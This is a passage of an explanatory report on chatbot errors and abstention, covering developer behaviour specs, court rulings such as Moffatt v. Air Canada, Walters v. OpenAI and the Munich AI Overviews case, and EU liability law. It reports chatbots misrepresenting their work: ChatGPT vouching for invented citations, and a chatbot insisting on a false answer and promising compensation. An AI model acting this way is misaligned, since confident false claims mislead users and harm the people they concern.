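| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstentions |
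|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| Confidence and principles | 43 | 33 | 24 |
| Confidence and payoffs | 39 | 29 | 32 |
| Confidence, payoffs and principles | 36 | 20 | 44 |

Whether the simple instruction is too cautious depends on how much harm errors do. Zong and colleagues regard it as too cautious because it led the model to withhold about 26 answers that would have been right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the simple instruction and the full prompt are equally good, each with a net score of about 16. If errors do more harm than that, the simple instruction is better.

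The same instruction also affects different models differently. With the simple instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered almost none. Gemini's answers were false almost as often with the full prompt (32%) as with the simple one (33%). A deployer therefore needs to test its instructions on the model it uses, and test them again whenever the developer updates that model.

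Numbers in a prompt do not work as exact thresholds. In the version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above about 99%. The share of false answers stayed at about 42%. They also raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, so that no answer could be worth giving. This lowered the share to 29%, but GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds of the answers it could get right, which does not follow the arithmetic of the reward. A deployer that needs a firm limit would do better to withhold answers below a tested confidence score.

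### Published rules of behaviour

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, and many of these rules are defaults that deployers can change. The current version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, is dated 29 October 2026 and was announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It is organised around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's reasoning that the form of an answer should suit each user's preferences.

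OpenAI explained in 2025 that, under its Model Spec, expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. It ranks abstaining below a right answer but above a wrong one. A deployer that tells the model always to answer removes the option to abstain, so when the model doesn't know the answer, it will give a wrong one unless it guesses correctly.

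OpenAI's *Model Spec* leaves deployers considerable freedom to give such instructions. OpenAI sets the outer limits, companies that build on its models (deployers here, though OpenAI calls them "developers") direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. The 2025 *Model Spec* separated "root-level" rules from user-level and guideline-level defaults, which deployers or users could override. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the February 2025 version made expressing uncertainty a guideline, and made not lying and avoiding factual errors user-level rules. A deployer could therefore override all three.

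Infobae reports that the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec made the control and disclosure of side effects a user-level principle, so the spec still has levels. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. Deployers can therefore probably still tell a model to leave out its hedges.

There are good reasons to let deployers switch off expressions of doubt. A quiz game or a program that needs a bare number has little use for a hedge. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends following instructions even where some people would dislike the result, because the company values human autonomy. But the deployer's autonomy can conflict with the user's. A user who cannot see the deployer's standing instructions does not know that expressions of doubt have been switched off, and so cannot choose to switch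 them back on.

Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution, a written set of principles for its Claude models. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company judges honesty as part of a model's adherence to the constitution. The criteria include expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. Like OpenAI's ranking, these criteria give no threshold for abstaining, so two models could both meet them while abstaining at very different rates.

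These rules describe what developers want, but the models do not always follow them. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely models follow it. GPT-5.2's answers about missing images clearly departed from the stated preference for admitting uncertainty, even under lenient instructions.

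### Human fallback and the price of caution

Passing doubtful questions to a person gives users some of the help they lose when a model abstains. Deployers decide whether to offer this, because they employ the staff. With the full prompt from Zong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 mini would pass 44 of every 100 questions to staff. It would have answered 35 of those wrongly and 9 correctly, so about a fifth of the staff's work would be unnecessary. Staff would not see the 20 questions that the model still answered wrongly.

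Caution also takes time and computing power. Hintsanen's software needs at least four generated answers for each one it delivers, a reasoning model does extra work before the user sees anything, and search adds another step. Refusals may drive users to a competitor that answers everything, and even hedges can put users off, as they did in the 2023 medical experiment.

A simple calculation shows how a company might weigh these costs. Let C be the cost of a reply by a member of staff and H the harm done by a wrong answer. If staff are always right, and the chatbot's answer has a probability p of being right, passing the question on is worthwhile when

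(1 − p)H > C, or p < 1 − C/H

Suppose a staff reply costs the online shop $5 and a wrong answer about refunds does $100 of harm. The shop's assistant should then pass a question to staff whenever it is less than 95% likely to be right. But most customers who miss a refund may never complain. If the shop expects to bear only $20 of the harm, a 75% threshold minimizes its own costs, and customers bear most of the harm from the additional errors. If it expects to bear less than $5, it saves money by never passing questions to staff.

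## Court rulings on false statements by chatbots

Courts can give a company a stronger reason to prevent its chatbot's errors by ordering it to pay damages or stop showing a false claim. Some plaintiffs were users who relied on a wrong answer, like the customer who reads "60 days" in the invented example. Others were people or businesses that a chatbot had made false claims about to someone else. A warning on the page can reach the user, but if the user ignores it, it doesn't protect the reputation of the person or business the claim is about.

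### A customer who relied on an airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, also concerned a refund. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to look for a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot stated that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days but got no refund, although an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

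Moffatt sued only the airline, which had deployed the chatbot. The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal found that the airline owed this duty because Moffatt was its customer.

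Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

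In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the airline's website, on a page the chatbot had linked to. It found that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the website against another.

Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and Rivers calculated that the bereavement fares would have cost 979.48, including taxes and charges. Rivers awarded Moffatt the difference of 650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

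Rivers did not have to decide whether terms in Air Canada's tariff limited its liability, because the airline mentioned them but did not file them. Air Canada also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the system may not have used a language model. As a small-claims decision, the ruling does not bind other courts. Its reasoning would still favor the customer in the invented example. If she missed the real deadline because she reasonably believed the assistant, her loss would be the refund.

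### A radio host and an invented lawsuit

*Walters v. OpenAI* concerned a false statement by ChatGPT about the claimant, the radio host Mark Walters. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general, and gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT at first replied that it could not open the link, but later produced a summary. According to the summary, the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had no part in the case. Riehl, the only known reader of the summary, established within about an hour and a half that it was false, and he never published it.

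Walters sued OpenAI, which develops and deploys ChatGPT, for defamation. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, decided the case for OpenAI without a trial. She considered what the statement meant, whether OpenAI was at fault and whether Walters had suffered a loss.

A statement can defame someone only if a reasonable reader would take it as a statement of fact. Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's output that way. OpenAI's terms and the ChatGPT page warned of errors. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the link. That response was much more specific than a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes.

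Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it made errors. Judge Cason rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. She found that Walters had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently, while OpenAI had presented evidence of its efforts to reduce errors and warn users. She also considered Walters a public figure, so he had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility, and she found that he could not.

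Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. He would probably have lost even if ChatGPT had carried no warnings, so the judgment is weaker support for warnings as a defense than it appears.

The finding on care also depended on the evidence in the case. A claimant today could cite research on rewards that penalise wrong answers, or on withholding low-confidence answers, to show what a careful developer might have done. They would still need to show that the method they cite would probably have prevented the error in their case.

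### A chatbot that promised compensation

Chinese media reported in January 2026 on a judgment of the Hangzhou Internet Court, a court for online disputes. A user surnamed Liang had asked a chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in Hangzhou. Liang sued the company that provided the chatbot there, claiming 9,999 yuan.

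The court held that the promise bound nobody, because a chatbot is not a legal person and cannot declare an intention to enter a contract, and the company had not adopted the promise as its own. In *Moffatt*, Rivers also refused to treat a chatbot as a separate legal person, but this helped the customer, since Air Canada could not pass responsibility to its chatbot. The two results are compatible because Moffatt recovered a loss caused by misleading information rather than the value of a promise.

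The Hangzhou court then classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so it asked whether the company was at fault instead of applying strict product liability. The EU's new product liability directive, by contrast, counts software as a product. The court held that a provider must keep out illegal content but need only take reasonable care to avoid ordinary inaccuracies. It found that the company had taken reasonable care by displaying warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat page, and by using document retrieval to improve accuracy. It also found that Liang had not proved a loss or shown that the answer had affected his decisions.

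The court treated the warning as evidence that the company had taken care, but did not infer from it that Liang had accepted every risk of error. It also considered the technical safeguards. Under this reasoning, a provider that displayed the same warning but did nothing to improve accuracy would have a weaker defence.

### Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode in Germany

Google's AI Overviews are short texts that a model writes from web pages. They appear above the ordinary search results, with links beside them. In January 2026, someone searched for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed supposed tricks, such as luring customers into subscriptions, and included advice not to pay unjustified bills.

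The overview had mixed up the publisher with other companies. Its first source, a law firm's article, mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary. On 2 February, the two companies emailed Google a legal demand. Google answered that it could not process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

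On 28 May, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, granted most of the injunction the companies had asked for. It barred Google from repeating the false claims and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awarded no damages.

The result depended on whether Google was directly or indirectly responsible under German law. Someone who directly and unlawfully interferes with another's rights must stop, even if they are not at fault. A search engine that merely links to an unlawful page is indirectly responsible, and Germany's highest civil court had already ruled that it must act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google argued that this second rule applied because AI Overviews only present other people's information.

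LG München I disagreed for several reasons. The overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence the algorithms. It could also check an overview against its source pages without contacting their authors. Earlier courts had spared search engines broad duties to check content because the internet would be unusable without them. The Munich judges saw no such need for AI Overviews, since ordinary links already make the web usable.

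They added that the narrower rule would leave victims without protection. The owners of the linked websites had not made the false claims, so the publisher could not sue them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can be unlawful on its own if people understand it without reading the article. The overview was self-contained and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if users had to treat it as unreliable and read every source.

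The court's reasoning leaves open whether a prominent warning beside the text would have changed the outcome. The court relied partly on the absence of any sign that the text was unreliable. But it also reasoned that the chance to check a statement does not remove liability, so it is doubtful that a standing notice would have protected Google. A hedge on a particular claim might have had more effect, because it changes what the sentence asserts.

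Google had stopped showing the disputed texts by the time of the judgment, and newer overviews warned readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious company. The court still saw a risk of repetition because Google had given no binding undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again. The wording of overviews varies from one search to the next, so the disappearance of one bad answer is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

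The judges considered whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint, but did not need to decide because the publisher had complained. The Hamburg Regional Court had taken that approach in an order of 29 September 2025, according to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026). In that case, an overview contained invented, sharp customer criticism of a company, and Google ignored the company's complaint. The Hamburg court attributed the text directly to Google but did not make it liable for every technical error. Google's duty to act began when the company gave specific evidence that the claim was false.

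Google announced that it would appeal the Munich ruling. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" rather than how AI Overviews work. No higher court ruled on the case. The parties settled, according to later reporting by The Decoder cited in Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google* adds that neither side would explain why the case ended or say whether Google had paid anything.

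The Aachen Regional Court has since adopted the Munich court's description of AI answers as new and independent statements, as Search Engine Journal reports. In August 2026, a doctor learned that Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers to searches, was attributing another man's criminal conviction and employment disputes to him. Both men had been professors. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, writes that the doctor complained to Google the same day, that Google declined to act, and that a lawyer's letter in September also failed. On 24 September, the court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. It issued the order urgently and without hearing Google, which can still challenge it.

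A Berlin court took the opposite view of AI Overviews in a June 2026 trade mark case. A perfume company objected to overviews that named its brands beside links to cheaper imitations. The court saw the overviews as a new format for search results and held that Google had only limited, indirect responsibility. It found no trade mark infringement, and it rejected the unfair competition claim because the company and Google were not competitors, according to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*.

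Differences in the facts explain much of this disagreement. The overview in the Berlin case accurately repeated what other websites said, while those in the Munich and Aachen cases made connections that none of their sources made. A court could hold Google fully responsible for invented claims and treat accurate summaries more like search results. Still, the Berlin and Munich courts described the same product in incompatible ways, and the Munich settlement removed an early chance for a higher court to choose between them.

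### Pending American cases and Section 230

In October 2025, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for at least $15 million. He alleges that its AI models falsely linked him to sexual assault and other crimes and invented sources for the claims. In November 2025, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had misused developer tools to produce false statements and had not identified anyone who was misled. Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta, which settled in August 2025 and made him an adviser.

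Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview. It alleges that the overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If Wolf River can prove this, it will have shown that readers believed the claim and that it lost money, both of which were missing in *Walters*. A court may also decide that Wolf River, as a local business, is not a public figure, and the company would then usually have to prove only negligence.

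Courts hearing such cases may also have to consider Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". For example, it protects a social network when a user posts a false accusation. But the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company can lose the protection for a statement it helped create.

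The argument for protecting chatbots is that their text ultimately comes from other people, through the training data or the pages a search tool retrieves, and that the user's prompt also helps determine the result. A model that copies a sentence from a web page and identifies the source resembles an ordinary search engine, which courts have protected.

The Section 230 defense is much weaker when the model invents a claim. No website or user supplied the accusation against Walters, so it is hard to identify another provider of that information. US courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, and a service whose model made up the false claim seems to have done so. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated text can go beyond what Section 230 protects, but his remark was not a ruling.

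The court in *Walters* did not decide whether Section 230 protects chatbot output, because OpenAI won on defamation law. A likely middle position is that Section 230 protects faithful reproduction of other people's statements but not new false claims. This would resemble the distinction between the Berlin and Munich cases, although the laws differ. It would leave difficult cases, such as a summary that makes a true report false by omitting a qualification.

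### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts hold lawyers responsible when they rely on a chatbot's false statements. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, two lawyers filed arguments that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He held that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. The lawyers had made their position worse by standing by the citations after the court questioned them.

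The legal test here is whether the professional made a reasonable inquiry before signing. A warning from the developer can make a failure to check look less excusable, but the professional has a duty to check even without one. Lawyers have the training and the databases to check a citation, and the judge and the other side depend on them to do it.

Courts have since imposed heavier penalties. In September 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. It refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the problem. In June 2025, the High Court in London considered a case in which 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that lawyers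 could face contempt proceedings in serious cases.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that involve AI-generated falsehoods. It contained more than 600 decisions by December 2025 and was growing by several a day, so the total must now be much higher. Many of the decisions concern people who represented themselves, and some courts gave only a warning, so the total is not a count of lawyers punished.

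These sanctions show who must answer to the court for the filing. The courts did not decide whether the lawyer or client could recover anything from the tool's developer, because no developer was a party.

### Whether a warning moves responsibility to the reader

The four main rulings against or in favour of companies differ in more than their view of warnings:

| Case | Claimant | Remedy sought | Fault required | Role of warnings or checking |
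|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | User | Damages | Yes | A link to the correct policy did not excuse the error |
| *Walters* | Subject of the claim | Damages | Yes | Warnings helped show that the reader would not take the claim as fact |
| Hangzhou | User | Damages | Yes | Warnings helped show reasonable care |
| Munich | Subjects of the claims | Injunction | No | Users' ability to check did not excuse the error |

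A general warning alone did not shift responsibility to the reader in any of these cases. OpenAI could also point to the specific message about the link, Riehl's experience and the fact that Walters had suffered no loss. The Hangzhou company had technical safeguards, and its opponent could not prove harm. Google provided links, but the court found that the text itself gave no sign of being unreliable. The Air Canada decision mentions no warning on the chatbot.

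The difference in remedies explains much of the split. Damages compensate for past harm, so courts usually ask whether the company was at fault and whether the claimant suffered a loss. An injunction only requires the company to stop, and a German court can order one without finding fault. Evidence like that of OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors would therefore have helped Google much less in Munich. Walters might have done better with a German-style claim for an injunction, since he would not have needed to prove a financial loss.

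Whether the claimant complained to the company before suing also matters. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, while the claimants in Munich, Hamburg and Aachen all told Google about the false claims before going to court. Once a company has specific evidence of an error, a general warning that errors happen is a poor excuse for repeating it. A US court could reach the same conclusion under a negligence test, because ignoring the complaint may be careless.

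Air Canada lost and the Hangzhou company won, although both cases required fault. The main difference is probably what each company could be expected to know. Air Canada wrote its own refund policy and could easily test whether its chatbot described it correctly. A general chatbot answers questions about many universities, and its provider cannot check every answer in advance. Moffatt also proved reliance and a loss, which Liang did not. Customers have good reason to expect a company to know its own rules, so a warning seems a weaker defence for the online shop than for the developer of a general chatbot.

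The courts still disagree about how readers treat a chatbot's answers. Cason thought that a reasonable person who had received warnings would not take ChatGPT's summary as fact, while the Munich judges thought that users would normally have no reason to check a complete and confident answer. In experiments, people often accept wrong answers and rarely open links, which fits the Munich view of ordinary users better. The reader in Cason's case was unusual because he was a journalist who already knew that ChatGPT invented things and who checked its answer. Her conclusion should carry less weight in a case where customers believed the false claim and acted on it.

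The low level of these courts limits how much anyone can infer from their rulings. *Moffatt* came from a small-claims tribunal, *Walters* from a county-level trial court, and the Munich and Aachen decisions from urgent proceedings at first instance. The Hangzhou judgment became final because neither side appealed, but other Chinese courts do not have to follow it. A higher court in any of these countries could still give warnings much more or less legal effect.

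## Statutory duties, contracts and insurance along the chain

Legislation can require companies to take precautions before an error causes harm, while contracts and insurance affect which company pays for the harm. The most detailed legislation is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. In July 2026 the EU amended it and postponed the rules that deal most directly with accuracy.

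### What developers must tell companies that build on their models

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is an organisation that develops an AI model or system and offers it or puts it to use under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work. An online shop that builds its own support assistant on a licensed model is both provider and deployer. If the shop buys a finished assistant, the vendor is the provider.

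The European Commission's text of *Article 53* sets out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They must give anyone who plans to build on a model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations", although they may protect trade secrets. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025 under Article 113, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

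Annex XII lists the minimum content of that information, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the largest input it accepts, its licence and the origin of its training data. The list doesn't include error rates or any measure of how often the model abstains. The developer must also document its own evaluation results, but it must provide that document only to regulators, and only when they ask. A developer could therefore supply every listed item without telling the shop how often its model answers questions that the shop's documents do not cover. The shop could argue that such a weakness is a "limitation" it needed to understand, but in practice it will learn more from its own tests.

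Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties if their weights and certain other details are public, unless the EU classes them as posing systemic risk. A shop that builds on an exempt model has no right to the information those duties cover.

### Accuracy and oversight in high-risk systems

The Act regulates accuracy directly only in systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15, the provider must design such a system to be appropriately accurate throughout its life and must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower the accuracy. If a high-risk assistant tended to invent a figure whenever its documents lacked one, its provider would have to warn the deployer, at least after learning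 of the problem.

Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or chooses a metric, so the declared figure need not distinguish errors from abstentions. Article 15 leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so the Commission could ask for the shares of errors and abstentions to be reported separately.

The deployer has duties too under Article 26. It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

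None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the start date for the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems covered by EU product safety legislation, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

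Under Article 25, a company also takes on the provider's duties if, after a system is on the market, it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank would do the last of these if it turned a general chatbot into a tool for judging loan applicants. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new one. Since July 2026, Article 25 has expressly required it to tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and to give technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

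A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The bank could use this agreement to demand error rates, but the online shop has no equivalent right for an ordinary assistant.

### Why most support chatbots escape these duties

A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits and justice. Some AI in regulated products is also high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that most systems used in the eight areas fall outside the list. Answering a shop's customers about refunds is not on the list. The law firm ADVANT Nctm notes that the draft also excludes systems used only for customer service from the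 credit category.

In the draft's examples from public benefits, a chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular person's claim to care benefits is high-risk because its answers influence the decision, but one that only supplies existing facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt if the official must review them. Yet an invented age could lead to the wrong decision just as easily as a mistaken legal answer. The exemption relies on the official's review, and the experiments on links and warnings give little reason to assume that people will check a confident answer carefully.

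The regulated-product route to high-risk status is also narrow. The 2026 amendment clarified that a system meant only to assist users does not perform a safety function, so a chatbot that explains a washing machine's settings would not become high-risk just because it is built into the machine. A chatbot sold for diagnosing patients may still be high-risk as a medical device. The law firm Freshfields points out that a developer can't rule this out just by excluding such uses in its terms of service, because its advertising and instructions also count as evidence of the intended purpose.

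An ordinary support chatbot does face a few general rules. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission. Providers and deployers must also take measures to help their staff understand AI, a duty that the July amendment softened. The shop would comply by labelling its assistant and offering some training. The customer would then know that a machine had written "60 days", but the Act would not have required anyone to check whether the shop's documents contained the figure.

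### Who can be sued over a defective product

The AI Act gives people no right to compensation for a wrong answer. The revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for some kinds of harm without proving negligence. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, Pliauskaite's (2024) chart for the privacy association IAPP, lists AI systems and software that runs on a company's servers among the products covered. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed and supplied outside any commercial activity.

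A chatbot already on the market in November 2026 remains subject to the old 1985 law. The new directive's articles do not explicitly cover whether replacing the model behind an existing chatbot creates a new product. However, the ten-year limit on claims restarts under those articles when someone substantially modifies a product, which suggests that a large enough change could create a new one.

An injured person can sue the manufacturer, which includes any company that puts its name on someone else's product and presents itself as the maker. DataGuidance's *EU* reports that the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The supplier of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective, so both the vendor of a medical assistant and the developer of its underlying model could be defendants. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant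 can sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor is liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them, and that company can then seek a contribution from the others. The model's developer has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the product that contained the model. It might use this defence if the vendor required a bare number in every reply and did not allow "unknown" as an answer.

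The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

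A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability to the injured person. A warning may still help the company, because how it presents its product affects how much safety people can expect. A court may also reduce the award if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a specific instruction to ask a doctor. A doctor's failure to notice the error would not reduce what the company owes the patient.

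### Which harms count

The directive compensates only people, not companies. It covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, and financial losses that result from such damage, such as an injured person's lost wages.

Suppose a chatbot recommends five times the right starting dose of a blood-pressure drug, like the answer Warren and colleagues showed some of their participants. If a patient took that dose and was hurt, the directive would cover the harm. It would not cover the shop's customer, who lost only the refund, because its preamble states that pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself. Damage to reputation is not on the directive's list of covered harms either. The directive would therefore not have helped Jake Moffatt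 with his air fare, or the Munich publisher with Google's false claims about its shop. National law on contracts, negligence and defamation, which the directive leaves in place, still governs both kinds of harm.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have filled part of this gap. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to help claimants who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. Claimants could have used these rules for financial losses wherever national law compensated such losses. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. Even under the directive, the customer would still have had to show that the shop was careless.

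### A defective product or mere information

Even the injured patient could lose, because the preamble to the new directive states that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. A developer can therefore argue that its software worked normally and that the harm came from the meaning of a sentence.

In *Krone* (2021), the EU's highest court accepted a similar argument about a newspaper. An Austrian paper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the paper and ink.

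The comparison is weaker for a chatbot because its software produces the answer, whereas a newspaper's paper and ink don't affect what the article says. The new directive also requires courts to consider a product's design and technical features. A claimant could therefore argue that a medical assistant was unsafe because it stated doses without consulting a reference source, or because it could not decline to answer, rather than base the claim on the sentence itself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in a case about a teenager's death, allowing product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

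The design argument seems more likely to succeed, at least against products sold for tasks where errors injure people. The claimant would still need more than one bad answer, since people may not be entitled to expect perfection. The case would be much stronger with evidence that the product often invented doses and that a feasible check would have stopped it. A newer model's lower error rate would not be enough, because a product is not defective under the directive merely because a better one exists. The EU's highest court has not yet settled how the directive applies to a chatbot's answers.

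### Data protection and false claims about people

If a chatbot invents facts about someone, that person may have a claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. It also lets people claim compensation for non-financial harm, so it may cover some of the distress and loss of reputation that the product directive leaves out.

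The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these rules with two complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024, it complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block certain information but not correct it. Pretraining leaves a model likely to invent arbitrary facts such as birth dates, and the wrong date need not come from a stored record that somebody could edit.

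The second complaint, to Norway's authority in March 2025, was more serious. ChatGPT had falsely told a Norwegian man that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, mixing this with correct details about his home town and family. ChatGPT stopped making the claim once it began searching the web for information about people, but noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model. Neither complaint had led to a published decision by the end of 2025.

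If the authorities agree with noyb, a general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes will not satisfy the accuracy rule. They would then have to decide what correction means for a model. Blocking a false sentence protects the person in most conversations, while retraining is expensive and may not stop the model from inventing another falsehood. The GDPR does not cover every confident error, because it protects people rather than companies, and an invented refund deadline is not personal data about the customer.

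### Terms of service and indemnities

Developers use their contracts to make customers responsible for checking output. Under OpenAI's December 2024 consumer terms for people outside Europe, users had to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it and were not to treat it as a sole source of truth. The terms also capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, however large the loss. Consumer law may override such a cap, and in the EU the product liability directive will do so for the injuries it covers.

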